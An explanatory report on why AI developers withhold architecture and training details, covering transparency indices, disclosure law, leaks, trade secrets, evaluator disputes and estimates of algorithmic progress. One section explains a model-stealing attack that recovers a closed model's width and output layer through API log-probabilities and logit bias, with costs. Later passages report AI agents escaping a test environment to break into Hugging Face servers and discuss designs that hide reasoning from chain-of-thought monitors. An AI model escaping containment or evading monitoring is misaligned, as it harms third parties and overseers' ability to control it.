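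Chinese developers have disclosed more about training. In its report on V3, DeepSeek stated that training took 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.8 million chip-hours. It also gave the weight of the second-token loss and the share of documents rearranged for fill-in-the-middle.

Detailed reports also come from elsewhere. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model from a South Korean government project. The model has 688 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active, and 61 layers with 256 routed experts, of which eight run for each token. The report also explains what changed from the previous version, which had 192 experts and the same number of active parameters. *Motif 3* (2026) discloses an unusual amount about training data. The developers trained the model on about 12.5 trillion tokens, and roughly 70% of the text came from named collections released by Nvidia.

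Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. Without that recipe, outsiders can inspect and run these models but can't repeat the training.

### A closed and an open-weight model compared

*K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open-weight models. The table sets it beside GPT-6 Astra.

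| | GPT-6 Astra (closed) | K2-Horizon (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Not disclosed | Largest model: 379 billion parameters, about 24 billion active |
| Attention | Not disclosed | Largest model: full grouped-query attention in every layer |
| Experts | Not disclosed | Largest model: 192 routed experts per layer, 8 selected, plus 1 shared |
| Losses | Reinforcement learning for reasoning; pretraining loss not disclosed | Post-training includes distillation from several teachers |
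| Data | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and 1 billion images | Smallest model: 5.03 trillion tokens, then about 0.6 trillion in a later stage |
| Compute | Not disclosed | Smallest model: about 3 × 10²² operations, calculated from parameters and tokens |

The data figures for Astra come from OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a form that EU law requires. The form offers three ranges for the amount of training text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. OpenAI ticked the last. Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 (2024), trained on 15 trillion tokens, would fall in the same range, so the answer hardly narrows down how much text Astra was trained on.

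Elsewhere on the form, OpenAI states that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier model, which suggests a new pretraining run. OpenAI generated part of the training data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and collected some data as late as August 6, 2026, four weeks before the release.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most systematic comparison of disclosure is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. The newest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators covering the resources that go into a model, the model itself, and its use and effects after release. The team asked 23 companies for reports on their practices, and seven of the 13 it scored submitted one. For the other six, the team gathered public information with help from an AI agent,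 whose findings it checked by hand. Companies could respond and clarify their practices.

| Group | Companies | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. According to Stanford's institute for human-centered AI, the two companies disclose nothing about the data used to build their models.

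The overall average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the drop is probably due to stricter scoring, because the team added indicators and tightened several existing ones. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 (6 × 10²³ operations) but not in 2025. Meta's score fell 29 points and OpenAI's fell 14.

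A company's total score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is a poor guide to how much the company discloses about architecture, because the index also covers topics such as data sources, energy use and economic effects. DeepSeek scored only 32 although it publishes its designs in detail. The scores for basic facts about the model, which include its size and architecture, are more relevant here. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points in this category.

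Open weights don't guarantee a high total transparency score either. The five open-weight developers average about 50 and the eight closed ones about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the difference. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average 30. The scores are a year old and apply to the flagship models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, as listed in Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

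### What the law requires, and who sees it

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation. Under an annex to the Act, this documentation must include the architecture and number of parameters, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize, the training data, and the compute used, measured in operations. With a complete file, outsiders could answer most of their questions about a closed model, probably including what training loss it used.

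Under the EU AI Act, developers must provide their technical documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities, which must keep it confidential. Companies that build products on a model are entitled to a shorter set of information, which also includes the architecture and parameter count, but developers can protect trade secrets. Developers have to publish only a summary of the training content. Models with a free license and public weights are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations of training compute.

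American state laws focus on safety practices. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and restrictions, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of serious incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't require developers to publish the architecture, the parameter count or the exact amount of compute.

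New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires safety frameworks and rapid incident reports, but no description of a model's architecture.

### Leaks and remarks

In the best-known leak, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design with 16 experts. In March 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage that OpenAI's latest model had about 1.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips, so Huang may have known the number firsthand. He may also have been repeating the published figure, in which case his statement doesn't independently confirm it. OpenAI has not confirmed either report.

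An apparent insider can lack inside knowledge. In October 2023, a paper by Microsoft researchers listed the model behind ChatGPT as having 20 billion parameters. Many readers took this as an accidental disclosure, since Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor. The researchers withdrew the paper and explained that they had taken the number from a news article and had no direct knowledge of the model's size.

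Some supposed leaks contain errors that are easy to check. Lao Guo's Learning Space reported in *What's Inside GPT‑6's 'Spud' Release?* that OpenAI had released GPT-6 on April 14, 2026, with 5 to 6 trillion parameters. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Because the page got the release date wrong by almost five months, it is not evidence about the parameter count.

A developer's own staff are better informed, but their remarks are often vague and may describe plans that later change. Altman's reported remark about GPT-4's training loss has both problems.

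### Estimates from price, speed and benchmark scores

Anthropic sells one model at two speeds. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the standard version at $40 per million output tokens and a fast mode, which generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly, at $80. An outsider who assumes that speed is inversely proportional to active parameters would estimate that the model is up to 2.5 times smaller in fast mode. An outsider who assumes that price is proportional to active parameters would estimate that it is twice as large. The two estimates can therefore differ by a factor of five, even though the model is the same.

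Comparisons over time have the same weakness. Fable 5.2 is up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and costs less. A smaller model could explain this, but so could better software, newer chips or a lower profit margin.

Benchmark scores were once a better guide to a model's size. In 2021, Leo Gao of the research group EleutherAI compared the scores of OpenAI's commercial models with those in the GPT-3 paper and concluded that the model called ada had 350 million parameters and babbage had 1.3 billion. The GPT-3 paper lists widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for models of those sizes. Carlini and colleagues later measured the same widths in ada and babbage, which strongly supports Gao's estimates. Gao could use this method because OpenAI had published scores for a series of models trained in the same way. Outsiders have no such series for current closed models.

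### Measuring a model's width through its interface

The measurement by Carlini and colleagues uses the last step of the transformer, in which a matrix W turns a vector g into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

z = W g

The vector has h entries, where h is the model's width, while the vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, so the scores can't all vary independently. Suppose the width is 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, and W produces the first entry, the second entry and their sum. The third score is then the sum of the first two for every prompt. An outsider who collects the scores for many prompts can find the width by counting the independent directions in which they vary, which in this example is two.

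In real models, rounding adds slight variation in every other direction. The researchers therefore looked for a sharp drop in the singular values, which measure how much the scores vary in each direction. In five of the six open models tested, the drop came at the true width or one short of it. For the smallest GPT-2, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

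Commercial interfaces didn't return these scores. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. That was enough. If a large bias B lifts token i into the top five next to the usual favorite R, and their log-probabilities are y_i and y_R, then

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

If token i is given a bias of 20 and the returned log-probabilities are −0.5 for i and −1 for R, then i's score without the bias is 19.5 below R's. Each query reveals four scores this way. For a model of width h, the method needs slightly more than h prompts and the scores of slightly more than h tokens for each prompt, so a width of 2,048 takes about a million short queries.

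The team got OpenAI's permission to test five models. OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
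| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Finlayson and colleagues, who discovered the same weakness independently, did publish an estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo of about 4,096.

This attack is the most reliable of the outside methods because the developer confirmed the results, but it reveals little. In a model of GPT-3's size, the output projection matrix W has only about 0.4% of the parameters, and the attack recovers it only up to an unknown linear transformation. The researchers saw no obvious way to extend it to other layers, so it can't reveal the attention design, the experts or the depth.

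Width also doesn't determine a model's size. A.X K2 and Kimi K3 both have a width of 7,168, but K3 has four times as many parameters. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288 but far fewer parameters than either.

The method also became harder to use, because Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Without log-probabilities, an attacker who can still set biases needs about 15 times as many queries for each score. A developer could also make the method return a false width. The researchers added extra random dimensions to the last layer of the smallest GPT-2, which made its width appear to be 1,024 with no noticeable effect on its predictions. A width measured today without the developer's confirmation would therefore be less trustworthy than the 2024 results.

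### Speculative rebuilds

Some outsiders write code for what they think a closed model looks like. OpenMythos, a public project from 2026, implements a guess that Claude Mythos is a looped transformer with mixture-of-experts layers. The guess is based on published research about such models and speculation about how Mythos works, not on Mythos's weights or any description from Anthropic.

Training such a rebuild could show that the design works, but not that Anthropic uses it. The eleven high-scoring open-weight models in the Alibaba survey reach similar scores with very different designs, so matching a closed model's performance would leave many candidates. Stronger evidence would have to come from something that differs between designs, such as how response time grows with prompt length, although a provider's software can hide that too.

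Predictions about open-weight models are easier to check. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) had predicted that large models would keep the ability to look up any part of the earlier text in some of their layers, but in less than half of them. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and released its configuration ten days later. K3 has 24 such layers out of 93, or 26%, which fits the prediction. The test wasn't very demanding, since ratios close to one in four were already common among published hybrid models. Developers of closed models don't release the configuration, so wrong guesses about those models can go uncorrected.

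### Surveys cover the developers who publish

The Alibaba survey drew on official papers, model cards and released configurations. Tan and colleagues say they chose the records by hand and didn't weight them by market share. Disclosure within that sample is nearly complete. All eleven high-scoring models have published parameter counts, from 27 billion to 2.8 trillion, and the ten mixture-of-experts models also have published active parameter counts.

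The models missing from the survey include the strongest. In the Artificial Analysis ranking of September 1, 2026, which Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open. If all four open models used sparse attention, the share of the top eight that used it could be anywhere from 50% to 100%. If none of them did, the share could be from zero to 50%. Studying the open models more closely wouldn't narrow either range.

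Closed models may not resemble open ones, because their developers work under different conditions. Export controls have limited Chinese developers' access to the best chips, which gives them a strong reason to reduce memory use and computation. The largest closed developers have more chips but also serve far more requests, so they gain more from each reduction. These pressures could lead to the same designs or to different ones. The rising share of hybrids in the survey can't settle whether closed developers have kept full attention, because the survey covers only open models.

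## Why developers keep architectural details confidential

OpenAI cited competition and safety when it left the architecture out of its GPT-4 report. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was the more pressing reason, though he expected safety to matter more later. Most developers have explained less, so outsiders have to infer their motives from what they withhold and what they publish.

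### What a few lines of code are worth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described methods that act as "compute multipliers" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025). The term means roughly the same as compute-equivalent gain, except that he also counts more efficient use of the hardware. According to Amodei, every leading company regularly finds such methods. Most are worth about 1.2×, some about 2×, and occasionally one is worth about 10×.

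Two months later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said that many algorithmic secrets are "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". His own multipliers make that figure plausible. If a training run costs C with a method that has a gain of g, it would cost gC without it, so the method saves (g − 1)C. A 1.2× method saves $100 million on a $500 million run, and a 2× method saves the same amount on a $100 million run. Such methods can also be very short to write. For example, the switch to pre-norm, worth 1.87× in Gundlach and colleagues' small models, takes a few lines of code.

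A rival who learned of such a method could write the code within days, but would then have to test it and train a new model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes about three months for the training run alone. The rival would benefit more from needing less compute for experiments, which take up most of AI companies' research compute. Most proposed changes to the transformer don't help, so a rival who already knows which change works at scale can skip many of those experiments.

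If competition is the main motive, developers should withhold work that saves compute and publish the rest. Anthropic's behavior fits this fairly well. Amodei told the same audience that the company had published all its work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and that this work had no commercial value for about four years. He presented publishing it as a public service, which may also be true.

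Secrets of this kind don't last long, however. OpenAI did not publish the training method for o1, its first reasoning model, yet several other developers released reasoning models within months. Epoch AI suggests that a breakthrough can help rivals just by showing that something is possible. Researchers also change employers and talk to one another, and rivals may find the same method independently. Amodei expected American companies to match DeepSeek's low training costs mainly through their own progress. Secrecy therefore gives a developer a lead of months more often than years, which can still be worth a lot when customers switch to the best model.

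Competition is a better explanation for withholding methods than for withholding model sizes, because rivals can't copy a parameter count. Developers may withhold sizes because the total and active parameter counts would help customers and rivals estimate what a model costs to run, and from that the developer's profit margin. This is a guess, since no developer has given it as a reason.

### Trade secrets and patents

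American law protects methods mainly through patents, which require the inventor to disclose the method, and trade secrets. A trade secret is information that has economic value because others don't know it, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. Protection can last indefinitely but ends if the information is published. It also doesn't stop a competitor from discovering the method independently or working it out from a lawfully obtained product.

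A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for up to 20 years from filing, even if they invented it independently. In return, the applicant must describe the invention well enough for other experts to reproduce it, and the patent office normally publishes the application after 18 months. Google obtained an American patent on the transformer's attention-based design in 2019, but other companies have continued to build transformers.

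Patents protect training methods especially poorly because infringement is hard to detect. The owner of a patent on a new loss or attention layer would have to show that a competitor uses it, and a closed model's outputs reveal little about that. Patenting the method would disclose it to everyone, but the patent would be easiest to enforce against developers who publish their designs.

Trade-secret law has mattered more in disputes over departing staff. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor, so companies rely on confidentiality instead. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain source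 code and other secrets, which OpenAI denied. In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI, finding that it described misconduct by former employees but didn't plausibly allege misconduct by OpenAI itself. The judge allowed xAI to revise the complaint.

As the case illustrates, a company in xAI's position cannot easily tell whether a rival is using its methods, because the rival keeps its methods confidential too. Preventing a leak is therefore more valuable than suing afterwards.

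The law also helps explain why companies withhold details that seem trivial. To sue over a secret, a company must show that it protected the secret, and a general rule of silence is easier to defend than case-by-case decisions about what employees may discuss. A company can also publish a detail later, but it can't undo a mistaken disclosure. Still, the law only rewards companies for protecting secrets they already want to keep. DeepSeek could have claimed the same protection for latent attention but chose to publish it.

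### Safety and national security

The safety argument is older than the commercial success of language models, and OpenAI made it before it had a significant product to protect. In January 2016, weeks after OpenAI's founding, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that the organization should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. The email, which OpenAI released in 2024, said "it's totally OK to not share the science". In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

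The safety argument for confidentiality, like the commercial one, starts from the fact that a published method saves compute for everyone who adopts it, including a hostile government or a careless company. Publishing also shortens the developer's lead, which could leave less time for safety tests before a competitor releases something similar.

Amodei made his remark about $100 million secrets while asking the US government for help against Chinese industrial espionage, which is a real threat. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding stole files about Google's AI chips and data center software while he was involved with technology companies in China.

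How much secrecy helps against a capable state is less clear. Amodei said he was sure that people were trying to steal the secrets, and that they might be succeeding. If they are, keeping a method unpublished mainly hides it from academics, small companies and the public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that closing American models wouldn't keep them from China, because its spies could steal them anyway, and that it would put the US and its allies at a disadvantage. His argument supported Meta's strategy at the time, as Amodei's supports Anthropic's.

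The case for confidentiality also depends on whether the concern is the size of a lead or the absolute level of capability. Epoch AI points out that if both sides adopt the same method, a tenfold difference in compute remains tenfold. Publication would then make both sides more capable but leave the country with more chips ahead. Someone worried mainly about losing a race could accept that, but not someone worried that more groups could build dangerous models.

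This explanation fits the secrecy around developers' most powerful methods. It doesn't explain why they also withhold facts that would help a hostile state very little, such as how many layers an older model has.

### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has reportedly tightened its vetting of research papers because of these concerns. The Financial Times described the changes in April 2025, based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). "Strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months before release, and researchers often needed to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", as quoted in Slashdot's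 *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

Six months is a long delay in this field. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of reaching a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, or by about half every six months. By the time a delayed paper appears, other developers may have found the same method or a better one, and the paper reveals much less about Google's current work.

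The rules may also protect Google's reputation, since some of the withheld work would not help rivals save compute. Former researchers said the company had held back work that showed its own models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

All of this comes from unnamed people and describes the rules as of early 2025. Google's researchers have continued to publish new designs, including one called Nested Learning in November 2025. But readers can't tell whether Gemini uses a published design or whether Google published it because Gemini doesn't use it.

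### Work that never becomes a paper

Some methods stay unpublished without anyone deciding to hide them. According to Amodei, most multipliers are small. Five improvements of 1.2× each would give about 2.5× if they combined perfectly, which is a large advantage for the developer, but each would be a minor result for a journal. Gains measured separately are also a poor guide to the combined gain, as Gundlach and colleagues found with their retro transformer. A developer needs to know only that the whole recipe works on its own data and chips. To convince other researchers, it would have to test each change alone, at several sizes and with several random seeds, and pay for runs that don't improve the product.

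Companies are even less likely to publish failures. Most proposed changes bring little or no improvement, and companies that test them privately have little reason to write them up. The same is true of open-weight developers. MiniMax, for example, published no scores showing the reasoning problems of its recurrent hybrids. Outsiders who assume that unpublished work contains a breakthrough will therefore often be wrong.

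These causes can't explain why developers leave out basic details, though. OpenAI listed the main dimensions of eight GPT-3 models in a single table, and a parameter count takes one line. For models offered in the EU, developers have already done much of the writing, because the AI Act requires confidential documentation.

Copyright lawsuits give developers a further reason to say little about their training data. They hardly bear on the number of layers or experts.

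### What developers gain by publishing

Publishing also helps companies recruit. Researchers build their reputations on papers, so a company that forbids publishing has to attract them in some other way. In the same 2016 email, Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, made a similar case to the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024. He argued that secrecy gives only temporary protection when a technology changes quickly, and that a company's lasting advantage is its team. He said that a company loses little by publishing and that engineers find it satisfying to see others follow their work. Publishing may also help DeepSeek compete for researchers with better-paying companies. Epoch AI puts junior research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000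 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

Outside researchers also improve published designs. DeepSeek, for example, adopted hyper-connections from a 2024 paper, and Tencent adopted them later, with researchers improving the design along the way. Zhipu has used DeepSeek's latent attention and Moonshot AI's recurrent layers in its GLM models, and Moonshot AI has adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. Each company got the results of experiments it didn't have to pay for.

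Publishing a method can also strengthen the competitors that have the most chips. Amodei expected American companies to adopt any of DeepSeek's efficiency methods they hadn't already discovered and use them in training runs costing billions of dollars.

A developer that is behind may still benefit from publishing its model if doing so hurts the leader's business. Customers who can download a good model for free will pay less for a slightly better one. They can also inspect the model and run it on their own machines, which makes it easier to trust a company they know little about.

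### Why Chinese developers and Nvidia publish more

Most of these benefits are larger for Chinese developers. They have fewer chips, so they gain more from outside research and can serve fewer customers themselves. Many foreign companies don't want to send confidential data to a service in China, but they may be willing to run a Chinese model on their own servers. The Chinese government has also encouraged open-source AI.

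Releasing a model's weights reveals most of its architecture, so a technical report gives away only the reasons for the design and the details of training. Developers still choose what to include in the report. The missing data recipes that Mozilla noted suggest that open-weight developers also keep some details secret when they don't have to publish them.

Competition between Chinese companies has reinforced their habit of releasing models openly. After DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, several others followed. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a motivation.

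Nvidia has a simpler reason to publish its work. It makes most of its money from chips, so it benefits when better and cheaper models from other companies increase demand for its chips. Its papers also show developers how to design models that run well on its hardware. This openness supports projects like Motif 3, whose training text came largely from Nvidia's collections.

These positions can change when the incentives do. In 2024 Zuckerberg defended open models partly by arguing that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to them. Epoch AI noted that by April 2026 Meta reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first and release open versions "eventually", and that Alibaba showed signs of moving toward closed releases. A company that starts selling its best model as a service has more to lose from giving it away. Such changes would be harder to explain if openness were mainly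 a matter of national culture or principle.

### Confidentiality and outside evaluators

Trade secrets become a safety problem when outsiders need them to judge a model's risks. Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that external evaluators should be able to publish their main findings independently. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026), citing two people familiar with the talks that followed, reports that both companies sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish.

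The companies were particularly worried about embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer and could later take what they learn to a rival. The proposed safeguards included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring them from working at two developers at once. Another person, with knowledge of past dealings, told Reuters that to assess risk, an evaluator may need some of the information a company considers most valuable, which leads to arguments and redactions.

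Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may tell readers when the cuts are large. According to Reuters' sources, both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, but by October 8 Anthropic seemed to have changed its position in talks with some evaluators.

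Architectural details that developers keep confidential can also matter for safety. Developers currently monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A design that let a model do more of this reasoning without writing it out could make the model cheaper or more capable but also harder to monitor. An evaluator who had to keep such a design confidential could report that monitoring had become less reliable but not explain why.

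The dispute over three dismissals at OpenAI involves both subjects. News broke in early October 2026 that the company had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate a serious incident it revealed in July. A group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

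*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it gave no specifics and didn't link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. In *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026), the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

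The researchers give a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which he considered his job. Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. They write that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she reported it within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and senior people at OpenAI supported the work.

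They also deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about a supposed new architecture that was harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree to limits on such designs.

The two sides may partly be describing the same conduct. OpenAI says its policies were clear, whereas the researchers say the company was still developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation during the work. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages in question. The researchers also warn that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak, which is hard to check because frightened employees are unlikely to say so publicly. Still, employees who aren't sure which technical details they are allowed to share will tend to share fewer of them.

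Confidentiality may also hold back safety research. The AI safety researcher Daniel Tan (2026), in *Notes*, suspects that developers have a store of alignment findings that they can't publish because these would reveal too much about post-training. His guess is based partly on how little Anthropic wrote about shaping Claude's motivations.

### Whether safety is the real reason

Critics of this secrecy argue that companies use safety to justify what they would do anyway, and there is some evidence for this. In 2023, Sutskever ranked competition above safety as a reason for secrecy. DeepMind reportedly held back papers that were merely embarrassing, and worries about rivals dominated the talks with evaluators.

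Defenders can reply that developers may be sincere about safety even when secrecy is also profitable. OpenAI's founders discussed withholding research years before they had much to sell, and a method worth $100 million to a competitor would be useful to a hostile government for the same reason. Because commercial and safety motives usually both lead to secrecy, we can't infer a developer's motive from its secrecy alone.

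Safety and commercial motives lead developers to behave differently toward people who can keep a secret. Concern about misuse is a reason to keep a method from the public, but not from a regulator or a trustworthy evaluator who needs it to assess the risks. Commercial concern is a reason to keep it from evaluators too, because their staff may later work for a rival. By this test, the negotiations that Reuters described show that commercial motives had a strong influence, even if Anthropic later gave some ground, but they don't show that the safety motive is false.

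Developers could compromise by disclosing the properties of a design that matter for safety, but not the design itself. A company could say, for example, whether a new model does more of its reasoning without writing it down. Even this would help rivals commercially, because they would learn that the approach works and is worth looking for.

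## Estimating progress in training methods that are not published

Outsiders can measure how well a model does on tests even if its developer hides how it was trained. If they also know roughly how much compute the training took, they can estimate how much compute the developer's methods save in total, without knowing any of the methods.

### Reading progress from scores and compute

If an older and a newer model score the same, the ratio of their training compute is the compute-equivalent gain from everything that changed between them. Two models rarely match this neatly, so researchers fit a formula to many of them, such as

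P = a + b log₁₀ C + g t

where P is performance, C is training compute and t is the release date in years. The fit gives b, the improvement from ten times as much compute at one date, and g, the improvement from one year at the same compute. A year of progress is then worth as much as multiplying the compute by 10^(g/b). If b is 0.8 and g is 0.4, the factor is 10^0.5, or about 3.2.

The date term covers everything that improved over time except compute, including new layers, cleaner data, post-training and undocumented fixes. It includes the full effect of unpublished methods, but the formula can't separate that from the effect of published ones. The effects of date and compute are also hard to separate, because newer models usually use more compute. For closed models, outsiders have to estimate even C.

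### Estimates from 3× to 60× a year

Three estimates of the yearly fall in training compute differ by a factor of up to 20:

| Published | Models | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Language models from 2012 to 2023 | Loss on text | About 3× | Pretraining |
| December 2025 | Frontier models | Many benchmarks combined | About 6× | Pretraining, post-training and data |
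| December 2025 | The cheapest models to reach each level, 2023 to 2025 | A combined benchmark score | 16× to 60× | The same, plus what latecomers learn from leaders |

The oldest estimate is from Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. It is now mainly of historical interest, because loss misses the gains from reinforcement learning. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

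Benchmarks capture these gains, but models quickly reach the top of each one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) addresses this by placing all models and benchmarks on one scale, where a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty. If models A and B are tested on one benchmark, and B and C on a harder one, B's two scores make A and C comparable. The paper then compares capability with training compute. According to Epoch AI's own summary of the same title, the compute frontier models needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year.

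The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. It fits a trend over time to models that reached a capability level with less compute than any earlier model. This measures how fast others catch up with a capability level after someone has reached it.

Matching an existing model is easier than being the first to reach its level. The first model may be wasteful, because its developer used as much compute as it took, and later developers can train on a stronger model's answers. The better this teacher model is, the smaller the model trained on its answers can be. A 40-billion-parameter model trained on answers from this year's best model might match a 100-billion-parameter model trained on answers from last year's. The smaller model then counts as more efficient,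 although its compute figure excludes the teacher's compute.

On the forum LessWrong, where *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also appeared, a commenter objected that two wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, largely determine the result. Their developers are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with a lot of compute, so almost any later model looked efficient by comparison. Someone defending the post replied that at three lower capability levels, which don't involve these models, the compute needed still fell by a factor of 16 to 26 a year. These figures support the bottom of the range much better than the top.

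Developers can measure their own progress more directly, because they know their compute and can rerun old methods. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) guesses how they do it and gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. From its old scaling curve, it calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so it reports a gain of 3.3×. But some methods work better in larger runs, so the gain might have been only 2.5× if the company had tested the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget. Davidson suspects that rumored gains of 10× a year were calculated at the larger budget, from the old scaling curve.

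### Byrnes's case that core methods improved slowly

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that learning methods account for such rates. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that changes to the architecture, optimizer and other core parts of training have together improved efficiency by less than 10× since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes 2× to 3× to mixture-of-experts layers, under 1.5× to the smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, and another 2× to newer changes they didn't test. His estimate excludes the gains from the transformer itself and from correcting the ratio of parameters to tokens.

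Byrnes attributes the faster published rates of progress partly to larger training runs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. If that advantage grew tenfold between 2018 and 2025, a historical fit would show an extra 10× of algorithmic progress, or nearly 40% a year, even if nobody had improved the transformer in that time.

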